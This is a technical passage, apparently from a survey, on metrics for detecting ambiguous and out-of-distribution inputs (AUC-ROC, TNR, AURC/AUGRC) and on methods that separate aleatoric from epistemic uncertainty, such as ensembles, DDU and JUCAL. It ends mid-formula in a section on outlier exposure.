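Suppose three ambiguous digits have entropies of 0.69, 0.60 and 0.20, and four ordinary ones have 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Flagging every digit with entropy of at least 0.60 catches two of the three ambiguous digits with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 adds one false alarm and catches no more ambiguous digits. A threshold of 0.20 catches all three, still with one false alarm, and lower thresholds only add false alarms. The ROC curve plots the share of ambiguous inputs caught against the share of ordinary inputs flagged. In this example, its height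 is two thirds over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest, so the area under it is 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.92.

An easier way to get the same number is to pair each ambiguous digit with each ordinary one and find the fraction of pairs in which the ambiguous digit has higher entropy. The ambiguous digits at 0.69 and 0.60 have higher entropy than all four ordinary digits, and the one at 0.20 has higher entropy than three of them. That makes 11 of 12 pairs, or 0.92. This area, called the AUC-ROC, is 1 when every ambiguous input scores above every ordinary one and averages 0.5 for random scores. A tied pair counts as half.

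AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling should not affect it when there are two classes. In the comparison by Singla and colleagues, however, it went from 0.87 to 0.85 for cats and dogs and from 0.82 to 0.84 for skin lesions, both two-class tasks. Accuracy on the lesions also changed, from 85.9% to 86.3%, and scaling cannot change accuracy. The scaled and unscaled figures therefore probably come from separately trained networks. If so, a difference of 0.02 between two methods in that comparison could be due to chance.

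### TNR@TPR95 and the workload behind it

Anyone who deploys a detector has to choose a threshold. Weiss and Tonella argue that the choice should depend only on false alarms, because developers do not know in advance which troublesome inputs the system will meet. TNR@TPR95 uses a threshold chosen this way. It is the share of ambiguous inputs the detector catches when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs.

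The name makes sense only if ordinary inputs are the positives, so that keeping them is a true positive and rejecting an ambiguous one is a true negative. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found no agreed convention in the literature on OOD detection. The positives are in-distribution inputs in some papers and OOD inputs in others, and the choice is unstated in others still, so two papers can report different quantities under the same name. Liu and colleagues report the false positive rate with in-distribution inputs as positives, which is 100% minus the TNR.

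Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs, 100 of them ambiguous, and its TNR is 41%. It catches 41 ambiguous inputs and misses 59. It also flags 5% of the 900 ordinary inputs, which makes 45 false alarms. Just under half of the 86 flagged inputs are therefore ambiguous. If only 10 of the 1,000 inputs were ambiguous, the same detector would catch about 4 and raise about 50 false alarms.

A high AUC-ROC does not guarantee a high TNR. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a method that combines temperature scaling with a small change to the input, on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. ODIN's AUC-ROC for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers was 0.90, but with a threshold that kept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, it missed 51% of the house numbers.

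Which of two methods scores better can also depend on whether they are compared by AUC-ROC or by detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. For example, a test might have 10 ambiguous and 100 ordinary inputs. Method A ranks 2 of the ambiguous inputs above all the ordinary ones and the other 8 just below the ten highest-scoring ordinary inputs. Method B ranks 6 ambiguous inputs above all the ordinary ones and the other 4 halfway down the ordinary inputs. Counting pairs gives A an AUC-ROC of 0.92 and B only 0.80, but with five false alarms allowed, A detects 20% of the ambiguous inputs and B detects 60%. AUC-ROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so A's advantage between 10% and 50% outweighs B's advantage below 10%.

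Real detectors can also rank differently on AUC-ROC and on TNR at the 95% threshold. When Liu and colleagues tested detectors on photographs of textures, energy had a higher TNR than maximum softmax probability (47% against 41%) but a lower AUC-ROC (0.85 against 0.89). On Dirty-MNIST, Singla and colleagues report an AUC-ROC of 0.96 and a TNR of 28.5% for their ordinary classifier, against 0.86 and 34.1% for the same classifier after training on counterfactual images. If reviewers can handle one false alarm in twenty ordinary inputs, the detector with the higher TNR is the better choice. If the acceptable false-alarm rate is undecided, AUC-ROC is a reasonable summary, but the TNR at a few plausible thresholds would be more informative.

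The two numbers constrain each other, which allows a simple check on published results. The ROC curve cannot be higher than the TNR up to a false-alarm rate of 5%, and cannot be higher than 1 beyond that. The AUC-ROC is therefore at most 0.95 + 0.05 × TNR, whichever group is treated as positive. For an ensemble of five networks on Dirty-MNIST, Singla and colleagues report a TNR of 34.9%, which limits the AUC-ROC to 0.967, but they report 0.98. Averaging over runs cannot explain this, because the limit also holds for averages. Either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different scores or different test images. The ordinary classifier's 0.96 is just possible, but only if nearly all the ambiguous digits it missed lay immediately below the threshold. The Dirty-MNIST figures are therefore weak evidence for a real swap.

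### What AUC-ROC leaves out

A network can be badly overconfident and still have a perfect AUC-ROC. Suppose a two-class network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.999 on every ambiguous input and 0.9999 on every ordinary one. The entropies are 0.008 and 0.001 nats, so every ambiguous input ranks above every ordinary one. But the correct ranking doesn't help a patient who is told that a diagnosis is 99.9% certain when it is really 60% certain.

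AUC-ROC also does not depend on what proportion of the inputs are ambiguous. This makes it easier to compare test sets, but the workload example shows how much the proportion matters in use. Researchers often test on artificial mixtures. For instance, *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, a 2025 work on uncertainty estimates that need less computation, uses equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, a proportion that few deployed systems would meet.

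The choice of ordinary inputs also affects the AUC-ROC. In the example with seven digits, the one misordered pair involves the ordinary digit at 0.30, which might be a clear but oddly written 4. If the researchers leave it out to keep only tidy digits, the AUC-ROC rises from 0.92 to 1 without any change to the detector. Counting mildly ambiguous inputs as ordinary lowers it. Two published figures for the same detector are comparable only if both the ambiguous and the ordinary inputs came from the same selection.

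Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise a different objection, that AUC-ROC ignores how far apart the two groups of scores are. If every OOD input scores at least 0.51 and every in-distribution input at most 0.50, the AUC-ROC is 1, but a slightly misplaced threshold can make the detector misclassify many inputs. They propose the area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, which averages the two error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. AUTC is lowest when every in-distribution input scores 0 and every OOD input scores 1.

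That ideal is questionable for ambiguous inputs. Predicted entropy has to be divided by log K to fit the 0-to-1 scale. With ten classes, an exact two-way tie then scores only 0.30. A classifier that predicted the correct tie for every ambiguous digit and was completely certain about every ordinary digit would have an AUTC of 0.35, where 0 is perfect and a random detector gets 0.5. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC can conflict with calibration and that rescaling the scores changes it.

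### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous inputs that the detector flags. Average precision combines the two. It is the mean of the precisions measured at each ambiguous input, going down the ranking from the most uncertain input. In the example, the ambiguous digits are in first, second and fourth place, so the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and their average happens to be 0.92 again.

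Suppose there are ten times as many ordinary digits, with the same four entropies. Ten of them, with entropy 0.30, rank above the last ambiguous digit, so precision at that digit falls to 3/13. Average precision drops to 0.74, while AUC-ROC is still 0.92. Weiss and Tonella prefer average precision for this reason, since the inputs that a monitoring system should catch are usually rare. However, average precision on a test set with 10% ambiguous inputs is weak evidence of how well a system will do when 1% are ambiguous.

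Average precision also depends on which group counts as positive. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) uses in-distribution inputs as the positives when it tests OOD detection. With this choice, even a poor detector will score high if most of the test inputs are in-distribution. When the goal is to find ambiguous inputs, those should be the positives.

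### Measures that keep the degree of ambiguity

All these measures require each input to be marked as ambiguous or not, although a digit that splits people 50/50 is more ambiguous than one that splits them 90/10. If annotators' votes are available, researchers can instead compute the rank correlation between the entropy of the votes and the detector's score. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, chose this measure for ImageNet because vote entropy is continuous. They tested 18 methods, and almost all had correlations between 0.37 and 0.46, so no method stood out.

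A correlation of 0.46 is better than it looks because the maximum is below 1. Many images have unanimous votes, so their entropies tie at zero, while a detector gives each a slightly different score. If half the images tie at zero and all the others differ, even a detector that makes no other mistakes reaches only 0.94. Random error from having few votes per image lowers the maximum further.

Rank correlation can reveal failures that a yes-or-no test might miss. Pavlovic and colleagues compared networks' confidence during training with the uncertainty of their human annotators. The correlation was strongest for networks trained on soft labels from people, weaker for networks trained on the majority label from the same votes, and negligible for networks trained on the synthetic label probabilities of Ambiguous-MNIST. A network in the last group might still get a high AUC-ROC for separating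 the synthetic digits from ordinary MNIST, even though its uncertainty is almost unrelated to how hard people find the digits to read.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) also found an advantage for soft labels. It correlates the entropies themselves rather than their ranks. On CIFAR-10H-Hard, the correlation was 0.49 with soft labels and 0.35 with hard labels.

Neither kind of correlation shows whether the probabilities are right, since a network whose entropies are all a tenth of the correct size has a correlation of 1. Proper scores, which are best on average when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones, do show this. Examples are the cross-entropy loss and the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual probabilities.

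The result depends heavily on the label used for scoring. Take a digit that 60% of people read as a 5 and 40% as a 6, and compare an honest classifier that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 with an overconfident one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01:

| Scored against | Honest classifier | Overconfident classifier |
|---|---|---|
| the majority label "5", cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| the 60/40 votes, cross-entropy | 0.67 | 1.85 |
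| the majority label "5", Brier score | 0.32 | 0.0002 |
| the 60/40 votes, Brier score | 0 | 0.30 |

Lower cross-entropy is better, so scoring against the majority label favors overconfident classifiers. *How Certain are Uncertainty Estimates?* (2024) uses images of the Earth's surface sorted into 17 classes and computes cross-entropy against both the majority vote and the full distribution of votes. Only the score against the full distribution measures whether a classifier has learned the ambiguity.

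Proper scores require probabilities, so they cannot be used to assess an energy score. They also require several votes per image, which most datasets lack. An average over a whole test set may reflect the many ordinary images more than the few ambiguous ones, so it helps to compute the score separately on the ambiguous images.

### Risk-coverage curves and the argument over AURC

Most research on uncertain classifiers tests whether uncertainty can identify the classifier's errors, rather than whether it can identify ambiguous inputs. This task is called failure detection or misclassification detection. The classifier answers only the inputs on which it is most certain and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. The area under it, AURC, is the average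 selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued that researchers should use AURC instead of the AUC-ROC for separating errors from correct answers. Every classifier makes different errors, so each one effectively has its own test set. A method that lowers accuracy may add many easily detected errors, which raise its AUC-ROC. AURC depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well it ranks them. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields by AURC, the plain maximum softmax probability did best overall.

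Two years later, a group that included Jaeger criticised AURC in turn. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that it gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs rather than by the number of accepted ones. The difference is easy to see with ten predictions, one of which is wrong:

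| Place of the error, most confident first | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 9th | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10th | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first to second place improves AURC by 0.10, but moving it from ninth to tenth improves it by only about 0.01. AUGRC improves by the same amount for each place the error moves down. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives the general formula for an error's weight in AURC as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an error in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the most confident 1%, and it grows without limit towards the top.

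On a large test set, AUGRC depends only on accuracy, a, and on the AUC-ROC for detecting errors, A:

AUGRC = (1 − A) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

A classifier with 95% accuracy and an A of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0060. One with 90% accuracy and an A of 0.95 has 0.0095, which is worse, so AUGRC also addresses the original complaint about easy errors. Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

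*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) does not use AUGRC as a main measure because it gives less weight to confident errors, the errors the paper focuses on. It keeps E-AURC, the amount by which AURC exceeds that of the best possible ranking. The two measures mostly agree on its data, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The choice between them depends partly on which errors do the most harm. If people will act only on a classifier's most confident answers, errors among those answers should count for more. But then selective risk at the coverage they plan to use would be a more direct measure, since a method can have the better area and still be worse at 80% coverage, as *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out.

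AURC's heavy weight on confident errors is a serious problem for ambiguous inputs. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One had higher accuracy and ranked its errors better, but the other had the better AURC, mainly because a few of the first method's 446 errors were highly confident. The images in those few cases were either highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

Failure detection has a more basic mismatch with ambiguity, whichever area under a curve is used to score it. Suppose a classifier outputs the true probabilities for 90 ordinary images and 10 that are split 60/40 between two labels. It gets all the ordinary images right and, on average, 6 of the ambiguous ones. Its entropy separates ambiguous from ordinary images perfectly, for an AUC-ROC of 1. For separating errors from correct answers, the AUC-ROC is only 0.97, because the 4 errors have the same entropy as the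 6 correct answers on ambiguous images, and no classifier could tell them apart. AUGRC may provide part of the remedy, since it also works with errors that are not simply 0 or 1. With several votes per image, researchers could assign a loss of 0.4 when the classifier chooses the more likely label for an ambiguous image, whichever label the dataset contains.

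## Telling ambiguity from unfamiliarity with two scores

If the odd-looking 5 and a photograph of a shoe both get an entropy of 0.69, an entropy threshold will flag both or neither. A monitoring system should instead report the digit as "5 or 6" and reject the shoe.

Mukhoti and colleagues trained three networks on Dirty-MNIST, which mixes ordinary digits with synthetic ambiguous ones, and tested how well softmax entropy separated its test digits from the clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. The AUC-ROC was 0.83 to 0.84, which is poor for images as different as digits and clothes. The entropies of the clothing images overlapped heavily with those of the ambiguous digits.

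Most test sets hide this problem because nearly all their familiar inputs are clear. A high entropy then almost always means that the input is unfamiliar, so entropy detects OOD inputs well. In real use, familiar inputs are less often clear. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that detectors of unknown objects in street scenes often flag rare but known classes, because they cannot separate the sources of uncertainty.

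To tell ambiguity from unfamiliarity, researchers add a second score that rises with unfamiliarity but not with ambiguity. They compute it either from the disagreement among several networks or from how far an input lies from the training data.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train several networks separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and average their softmax outputs. The training data pushes the networks towards similar outputs on familiar inputs, but not on unfamiliar ones such as a shoe, where their outputs may well differ.

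The ensemble's predicted entropy contains this disagreement as a separate term. Let pₘᵢ be the probability that network m gives to class i, and p̄ᵢ the average of these probabilities over the M networks. Then

H(p̄) = −Σᵢ p̄ᵢ log p̄ᵢ = −(1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ pₘᵢ log p̄ᵢ.

Since log p̄ᵢ equals log pₘᵢ − log(pₘᵢ/p̄ᵢ), the sum breaks into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ Σᵢ pₘᵢ log(pₘᵢ/p̄ᵢ).

The first part is the mean member entropy, the average of the networks' own entropies. The second is the mutual information, which is zero when all the networks give the same output and positive otherwise. If someone picked a network at random and drew a label from its output, the mutual information would be how much, on average, you could learn about which network was picked from seeing the label.

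Three pairs of networks with the same average output show the difference:

| Outputs of the two networks | Predicted entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80/20 and 20/80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100/0 and 0/100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

*JUCAL* compares the first case to several doctors who all say they are too uncertain to make a diagnosis, and the last to doctors who give contradictory diagnoses. The average opinion is the same in both, but a patient would want to know which had happened.

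Mean member entropy is usually taken to measure aleatoric uncertainty, and mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning. If we knew which network was right, no epistemic uncertainty would be left, and the entropy of that network's output would be purely aleatoric. Since we don't know, we average the entropy over all the networks.

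MC Dropout does the same calculation with a single trained network by treating each randomised pass as one ensemble member. This avoids training several networks, but classifying one image still takes many passes.

The split also explains why one network's entropy is erratic on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a shoe and an odd-looking 5 have the same predicted entropy under an ensemble, but the shoe has higher mutual information. The member networks' mean entropy must then be lower for the shoe, so at least one network gives the shoe lower entropy than the 5. Anyone who deployed that network alone would treat the shoe as the clearer input. Mukhoti and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

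Separating ambiguity from unfamiliarity helps little on benchmarks with few ambiguous inputs. For five networks trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues found that predicted entropy and mutual information had AUC-ROCs within 0.01 of each other on each of three OOD datasets. But in their active-learning test on Dirty-MNIST, where ambiguous inputs are common, an ensemble that picked digits by mutual information clearly outperformed one that picked them by predicted entropy.

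Mutual information fails when the networks all make the same prediction for an unfamiliar input. A shoe looks like an ordinary 5 if every network gives it 99% for "5", and looks ambiguous if every network gives it 50/50. Mukhoti and colleagues saw something similar on a toy dataset of two crescents of points. The predicted entropy of three networks was high only along the boundary between the crescents, and was low even far from any training data. They attribute this to the data being so simple that all the networks generalised in the same way.

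### Measuring familiarity directly

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues, gets both scores from one pass through one network. It starts with an ordinary classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss, except that the network has residual connections and spectral normalisation, both described below. After training, DDU passes every training image through the network again and records the output of the last convolutional layer. The softmax layer uses this output, a list of numbers called the feature vector, to choose a class.

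For each class c, DDU then computes the mean μ_c of the feature vectors and their covariance Σ_c, which describes how they spread around the mean. These define one Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, for each class. If π_c is the class's share of the training set, the density at a new feature vector z is

q(z) = Σ_c π_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where N is the height of the Gaussian at z. The fit takes a single pass through the training set and needs no OOD examples.

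DDU first checks the density of a new input's features. If it is low, DDU rejects the input as OOD and ignores the softmax output. If it is high, DDU uses the softmax entropy to classify the input as ambiguous or ordinary. This works only if ambiguous inputs have a fairly high density, as they did on Dirty-MNIST, whose training set included thousands of ambiguous digits. If the training set had only tidy digits, the features of an odd-looking 5 could fall into a gap between the 5s and the 6s, and DDU might reject it.

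The Gaussians could also supply class probabilities, making the softmax layer unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues advise against this because the Gaussians that best describe where the features lie generally don't give the best probabilities. In a synthetic example with three classes and 4% label noise, Gaussians fitted class by class gave no aleatoric uncertainty at an ambiguous point. Keeping the scores separate also allows temperature scaling to correct the softmax output without affecting the density.

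The density is only useful if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. A classifier needs only the features that separate its classes, so it may discard whatever distinguishes a shoe from a 5 and give both nearly the same feature vector. This failure is known as feature collapse, and no density estimate can repair it afterwards. To prevent it, the distance between two feature vectors should stay roughly in proportion to the distance between the inputs:

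K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂),

where f(x) is the feature vector of input x, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit stops different inputs from collapsing together. The upper one stops tiny changes to an input from moving its features a long way.

Spectral normalisation enforces the upper limit by capping how much each layer can stretch distances. Residual connections help with the lower limit. A layer with such a connection outputs x + g(x), its input plus a correction, so information about the input can survive even if g discards it. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.5, for example, two points keep at least half their distance. This guarantee requires a factor below 1, but Mukhoti and colleagues set the cap for Dirty-MNIST at 3, so whether their network preserves distances well enough has to be tested experimentally.

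They tested this by separating the Dirty-MNIST test digits from Fashion-MNIST:

| Network | AUC-ROC, softmax entropy | AUC-ROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| VGG-16, deeper, without residual connections | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (DDU) | 0.83 | 0.999 |

Density separated the two datasets almost perfectly in the third network, but in LeNet it did worse than entropy. The three networks differ in several ways, so the table does not show how much spectral normalisation contributed. The CIFAR-10 tests are more informative. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, density in a residual network had an AUC-ROC of 0.96 without spectral normalisation and 0.98 with it. In VGG-16, the AUC-ROC was about 0.89 or 0.90 either way. Residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation, as Mukhoti and colleagues also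 conclude.

Images of clothes are a far-OOD test for a digit classifier, and results were much weaker on harder tests. On ImageNet-O, which contains photographs chosen to be difficult for ImageNet classifiers, DDU with a ResNet-50 had an AUC-ROC of 0.59. Softmax entropy scored 0.51, hardly better than guessing. DDU's second score would help little with inputs like these, because many of them would pass the density check and then be sorted by their entropy.

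An earlier single-network method, DUQ, also measures distance in feature space but uses one score for both kinds of uncertainty. It gives each class a centre and scores an input by its closeness to the nearest one, using a function that decays exponentially with distance. If the function is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance, and the centres of "5" and "6" are six units apart, a digit halfway between them is three units from each and scores 0.011. An input three units from the "5" centre on the side away from the "6" also scores 0.011. The first may be a familiar but ambiguous digit and the second unlike anything in the training data, but DUQ's score cannot distinguish them. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the fast decay makes an ambiguous input seem far from both centres.

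### Two scores on photographs of faces

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* tests the ensemble split on real ambiguous images. The ensemble consists of five copies of DINOv2, a large image network pretrained on unlabelled pictures, each then trained on FERPlus with a different random seed. The copies learned from hard labels rather than from the full distribution of votes. The paper uses mean member entropy as the aleatoric score and mutual information as the epistemic score.

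They checked the ambiguity score against the annotators' disagreement about each face. To check the unfamiliarity score, they corrupted the test faces in eleven ways, including adding noise, blurring and covering part of the face, each at five levels of severity. They also trained a single DINOv2 network to predict the distribution of the annotators' votes, so that its softmax output would reflect their disagreement directly.

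| Score | Rank correlation with disagreement | AUC-ROC, disputed faces | AUC-ROC, corrupted faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric, five networks | 0.657 | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Epistemic, five networks | 0.586 | 0.861 | 0.599 |
| Single network trained on the votes | 0.671 | 0.910 | 0.526 |

Each of the ensemble's two scores beat the other at its own task, but only by 0.012 on corrupted faces. The epistemic score was also far better at finding disputed faces than corrupted ones, so it was largely a second measure of ambiguity. The authors acknowledge that a single score can recover disagreement just as well, and the network trained on the votes did slightly better than the ensemble. They argue that having two scores is valuable because it lets a system respond differently to ambiguous and unfamiliar faces.

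Their routing rule checks the epistemic score first. If that score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image as out of distribution and sends it to a person. If only the aleatoric score exceeds its threshold, the system defers the decision and reports the face as ambiguous. Otherwise, it accepts the network's top label. The checks run in this order so that the system rejects an image with two high scores rather than reporting it as an ambiguous face.

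To test rejection, the authors mixed clean and corrupted faces in equal numbers and set the threshold to reject 70% of the corrupted ones. The epistemic score then retained 18% of the ambiguous clean faces, 1.8 times the 9.8% retained using the maximum softmax probability of a single network. But rejecting 70% of all images at random would have retained 30% of the ambiguous faces, so the epistemic score rejected ambiguous faces more readily than corrupted ones. The area under the curve of retention against rejection supports this conclusion, since it was 0.42 and random rejection gives 0.5.

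The test may be part of the problem, because a mildly corrupted face may hardly need to be rejected, and blur can make a face ambiguous as well as unfamiliar. The epistemic score did better on 176 images without a face, with an AUC-ROC of 0.75. It barely detected RAF-DB, another collection of faces (0.54). The authors consider this a good sign because the two collections are similar, but the ensemble's accuracy was only about 71% on RAF-DB, against 86% on FERPlus. Some of that drop may come from differences in how the two collections were labelled. If the rest comes from unfamiliar faces, the epistemic score failed to detect a shift that reduced accuracy.

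The paper also reports that the maximum softmax probability of one network is a better score for anyone who only wants to avoid errors. Its AURC was 0.073, against 0.086 for the epistemic score, and it takes a fifth as much compute.

### Does the split measure what its names suggest?

The face results fit a broader criticism. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the algebra of the split but question whether its terms should be called "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

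A learner whose only information about a digit is that it is a 5 or a 6 gives equal weight to every probability of "5" from 0 to 1. All its uncertainty should be epistemic, but mutual information makes up only 28% of the total and mean entropy the other 72%. Mutual information is highest for a learner that has ruled out ambiguity but has no information about which of the two digits it is, even though this learner has more information than the first. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

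Their objection to the aleatoric term matters more for finding ambiguous inputs. Mean member entropy averages the entropies of the networks' estimates of p(y|x), so it is only as accurate as those estimates. When Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average aleatoric score started high and fell as data was added in three of four cases. The test images stayed the same, so their true aleatoric uncertainty could not have fallen. Some of the early entropy must have come from too little training data. However, Mukhoti and colleagues found that softmax entropy stayed roughly constant as they trained on larger subsets of Dirty-MNIST, so the problem does not always arise.

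Wimmer and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then tested them on two kinds of new shape. Near-squares are ambiguous between the classes, while irregular polygons are OOD. They compared a deep ensemble with a Laplace approximation, which samples many variants of one trained network by making random changes to its weights:

| Test shapes | Deep ensemble | Laplace approximation |
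|---|---|---|
| Near-squares (ambiguous) | mainly the aleatoric score rises | mainly the epistemic score rises |
| Irregular polygons (OOD) | both scores rise | almost only the epistemic score rises |

Neither method got both rows right. With the ensemble, a high aleatoric score could come from a near-square or a polygon, so it indicated ambiguity only for inputs already known to be familiar. DDU and the face-routing rule sensibly check familiarity first, but the check fails if an unfamiliar input's unfamiliarity score is too low. Wimmer and colleagues found very low epistemic scores throughout their experiments. When they shrank the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to about 3×3 pixels, the ensemble's epistemic score hardly changed, although accuracy fell sharply.

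They doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before seeing any data, a learner should have maximum total uncertainty and maximum epistemic uncertainty. If the two maximums are equal, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when the input is ambiguous. On this view, the difference is at best a lower bound on the ambiguity.

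In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" may refer to the randomness of the training labels, the randomness of the test labels, the mean member entropy, or the entropy a model would still have after unlimited data. These can differ widely. For example, if all ten digits are equally common, a method that ignores the image and predicts how common each digit is would still have an entropy of 2.30 for a clearly written 5 after unlimited data. More data would not reduce this uncertainty, but it comes from the method rather than from any ambiguity in the digit.

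Bickford Smith and colleagues treat the two terms of the split as estimates of the uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data and the uncertainty that such data would remove, and warn that these estimates can be highly inaccurate. Mutual information can still be useful for choosing training examples, because it approximates how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the network's parameters. Success in active learning, like that of Mukhoti and colleagues, is therefore weak evidence that mutual information measures all the uncertainty that more data could remove. The link between "epistemic" and "reducible" is also contested, as the title of *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) indicates.

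They instead start from the decision and define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. If the task is to predict probabilities and the loss is cross-entropy, this gives the usual entropy. Other losses give other measures. The earlier diagnostic system, for example, has penalties of 10 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral. Disease probabilities of 3% and 97% have the same entropy, but the best action has an expected penalty of 0.30 at 3% and 0.03 at 97%, so the apparently healthy patient is the more uncertain case.

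A more practical reply is to keep the two components and correct their sizes. *JUCAL*, a method from 2026, does this because the amount of disagreement in an ensemble depends on choices such as batch size, dropout rate and whether each network sees all the training data. People rarely make these choices with disagreement in mind, so there is no reason to expect the right amount. Ordinary temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it raises or lowers both kinds of uncertainty together.

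JUCAL uses two constants. If fₘ is the vector of logits from network m and f̄ the average over the networks, its prediction is

p = (1/M) Σₘ softmax( [(1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ fₘ] / c₁ ).

The constant c₁ works like a temperature for each network, and c₂ moves the networks' logits further apart or closer together without changing their average. JUCAL tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled data.

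For example, suppose two networks both give "5" a logit 2 higher than that of "6" on one digit, while on another digit the leads are 0 and 4. The average probability of "5" is 0.88 for the first digit and 0.74 for the second. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the leads on the first digit stay at 2, so its probability is still 0.88. The leads on the second become −2 and 6, and its probability drops to 0.56. Applying a temperature of 2 to the average probabilities would instead lower both, to 0.73 and 0.63.

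In tests on text classification, JUCAL reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and five networks calibrated this way could outperform fifty with ordinary temperature scaling. These preliminary results show that the combined prediction improved, but not whether each component of the uncertainty now has the right size, because the method chooses its constants by how well the combined prediction fits the labels. A direct test would need annotators' votes for the ambiguous inputs and a separate set of unfamiliar ones, as in the face study. Separating the two components has so far shown little advantage on ambiguity alone, either on faces or in the ImageNet benchmark of Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh.

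### Ambiguous questions to language models

A language model, unlike an image classifier, can respond to ambiguity with a question about what the user meant. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example "When did the series The Office end?", which could refer to the British or the American series. Earlier methods have a model write several clarified versions of the question, answer each one, and measure how much the answers vary. This variation is again a mutual information, but here it counts as aleatoric because the answers differ with the meaning of the question rather than with the network. Nahum and colleagues object that the answers also depend on what the model has learned. A model that has learned only one of the two dates may give it for both series, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two rewordings of a clear question differently,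 which makes the question look ambiguous.

They therefore leave out the answers, group the clarified questions by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups. If three out of four clarifications refer to the American series and one to the British, the entropy is 0.56, and the system can ask which one the user means. Across three benchmarks, covering general questions, questions about images and database queries, the average AUC-ROC for detecting ambiguous inputs was 0.63, against 0.61 for methods that compare answers. The gain is small, but the new method generated between 4 and 26 times less text. The clarifications still depend on what the model knows. A model that has never come across the British series is unlikely to suggest it as a possible meaning, so the question will look clear.

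## What outlier exposure does to ambiguous inputs

DDU and deep ensembles train only on data for the classifier's own task. Outlier exposure adds a large collection of unrelated inputs and trains the network to give each of them a uniform softmax output. This is meant to make its outputs close to uniform for other unfamiliar inputs too. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed the method for detecting OOD inputs, and it often works well for that purpose. But it makes high entropy the sign of an unfamiliar input, when high entropy is also the usual sign of an ambiguous one.

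### How the training works

At each step, the program draws one batch of labelled images from the training set and another batch from the auxiliary outliers, which need no labels. It computes the usual cross-entropy loss on the labelled images. On the outliers, it computes the cross-entropy against a target that gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K. The total loss is

L = mean over training images of [−log f_y(x)] + λ · mean over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log fₖ(x′)],

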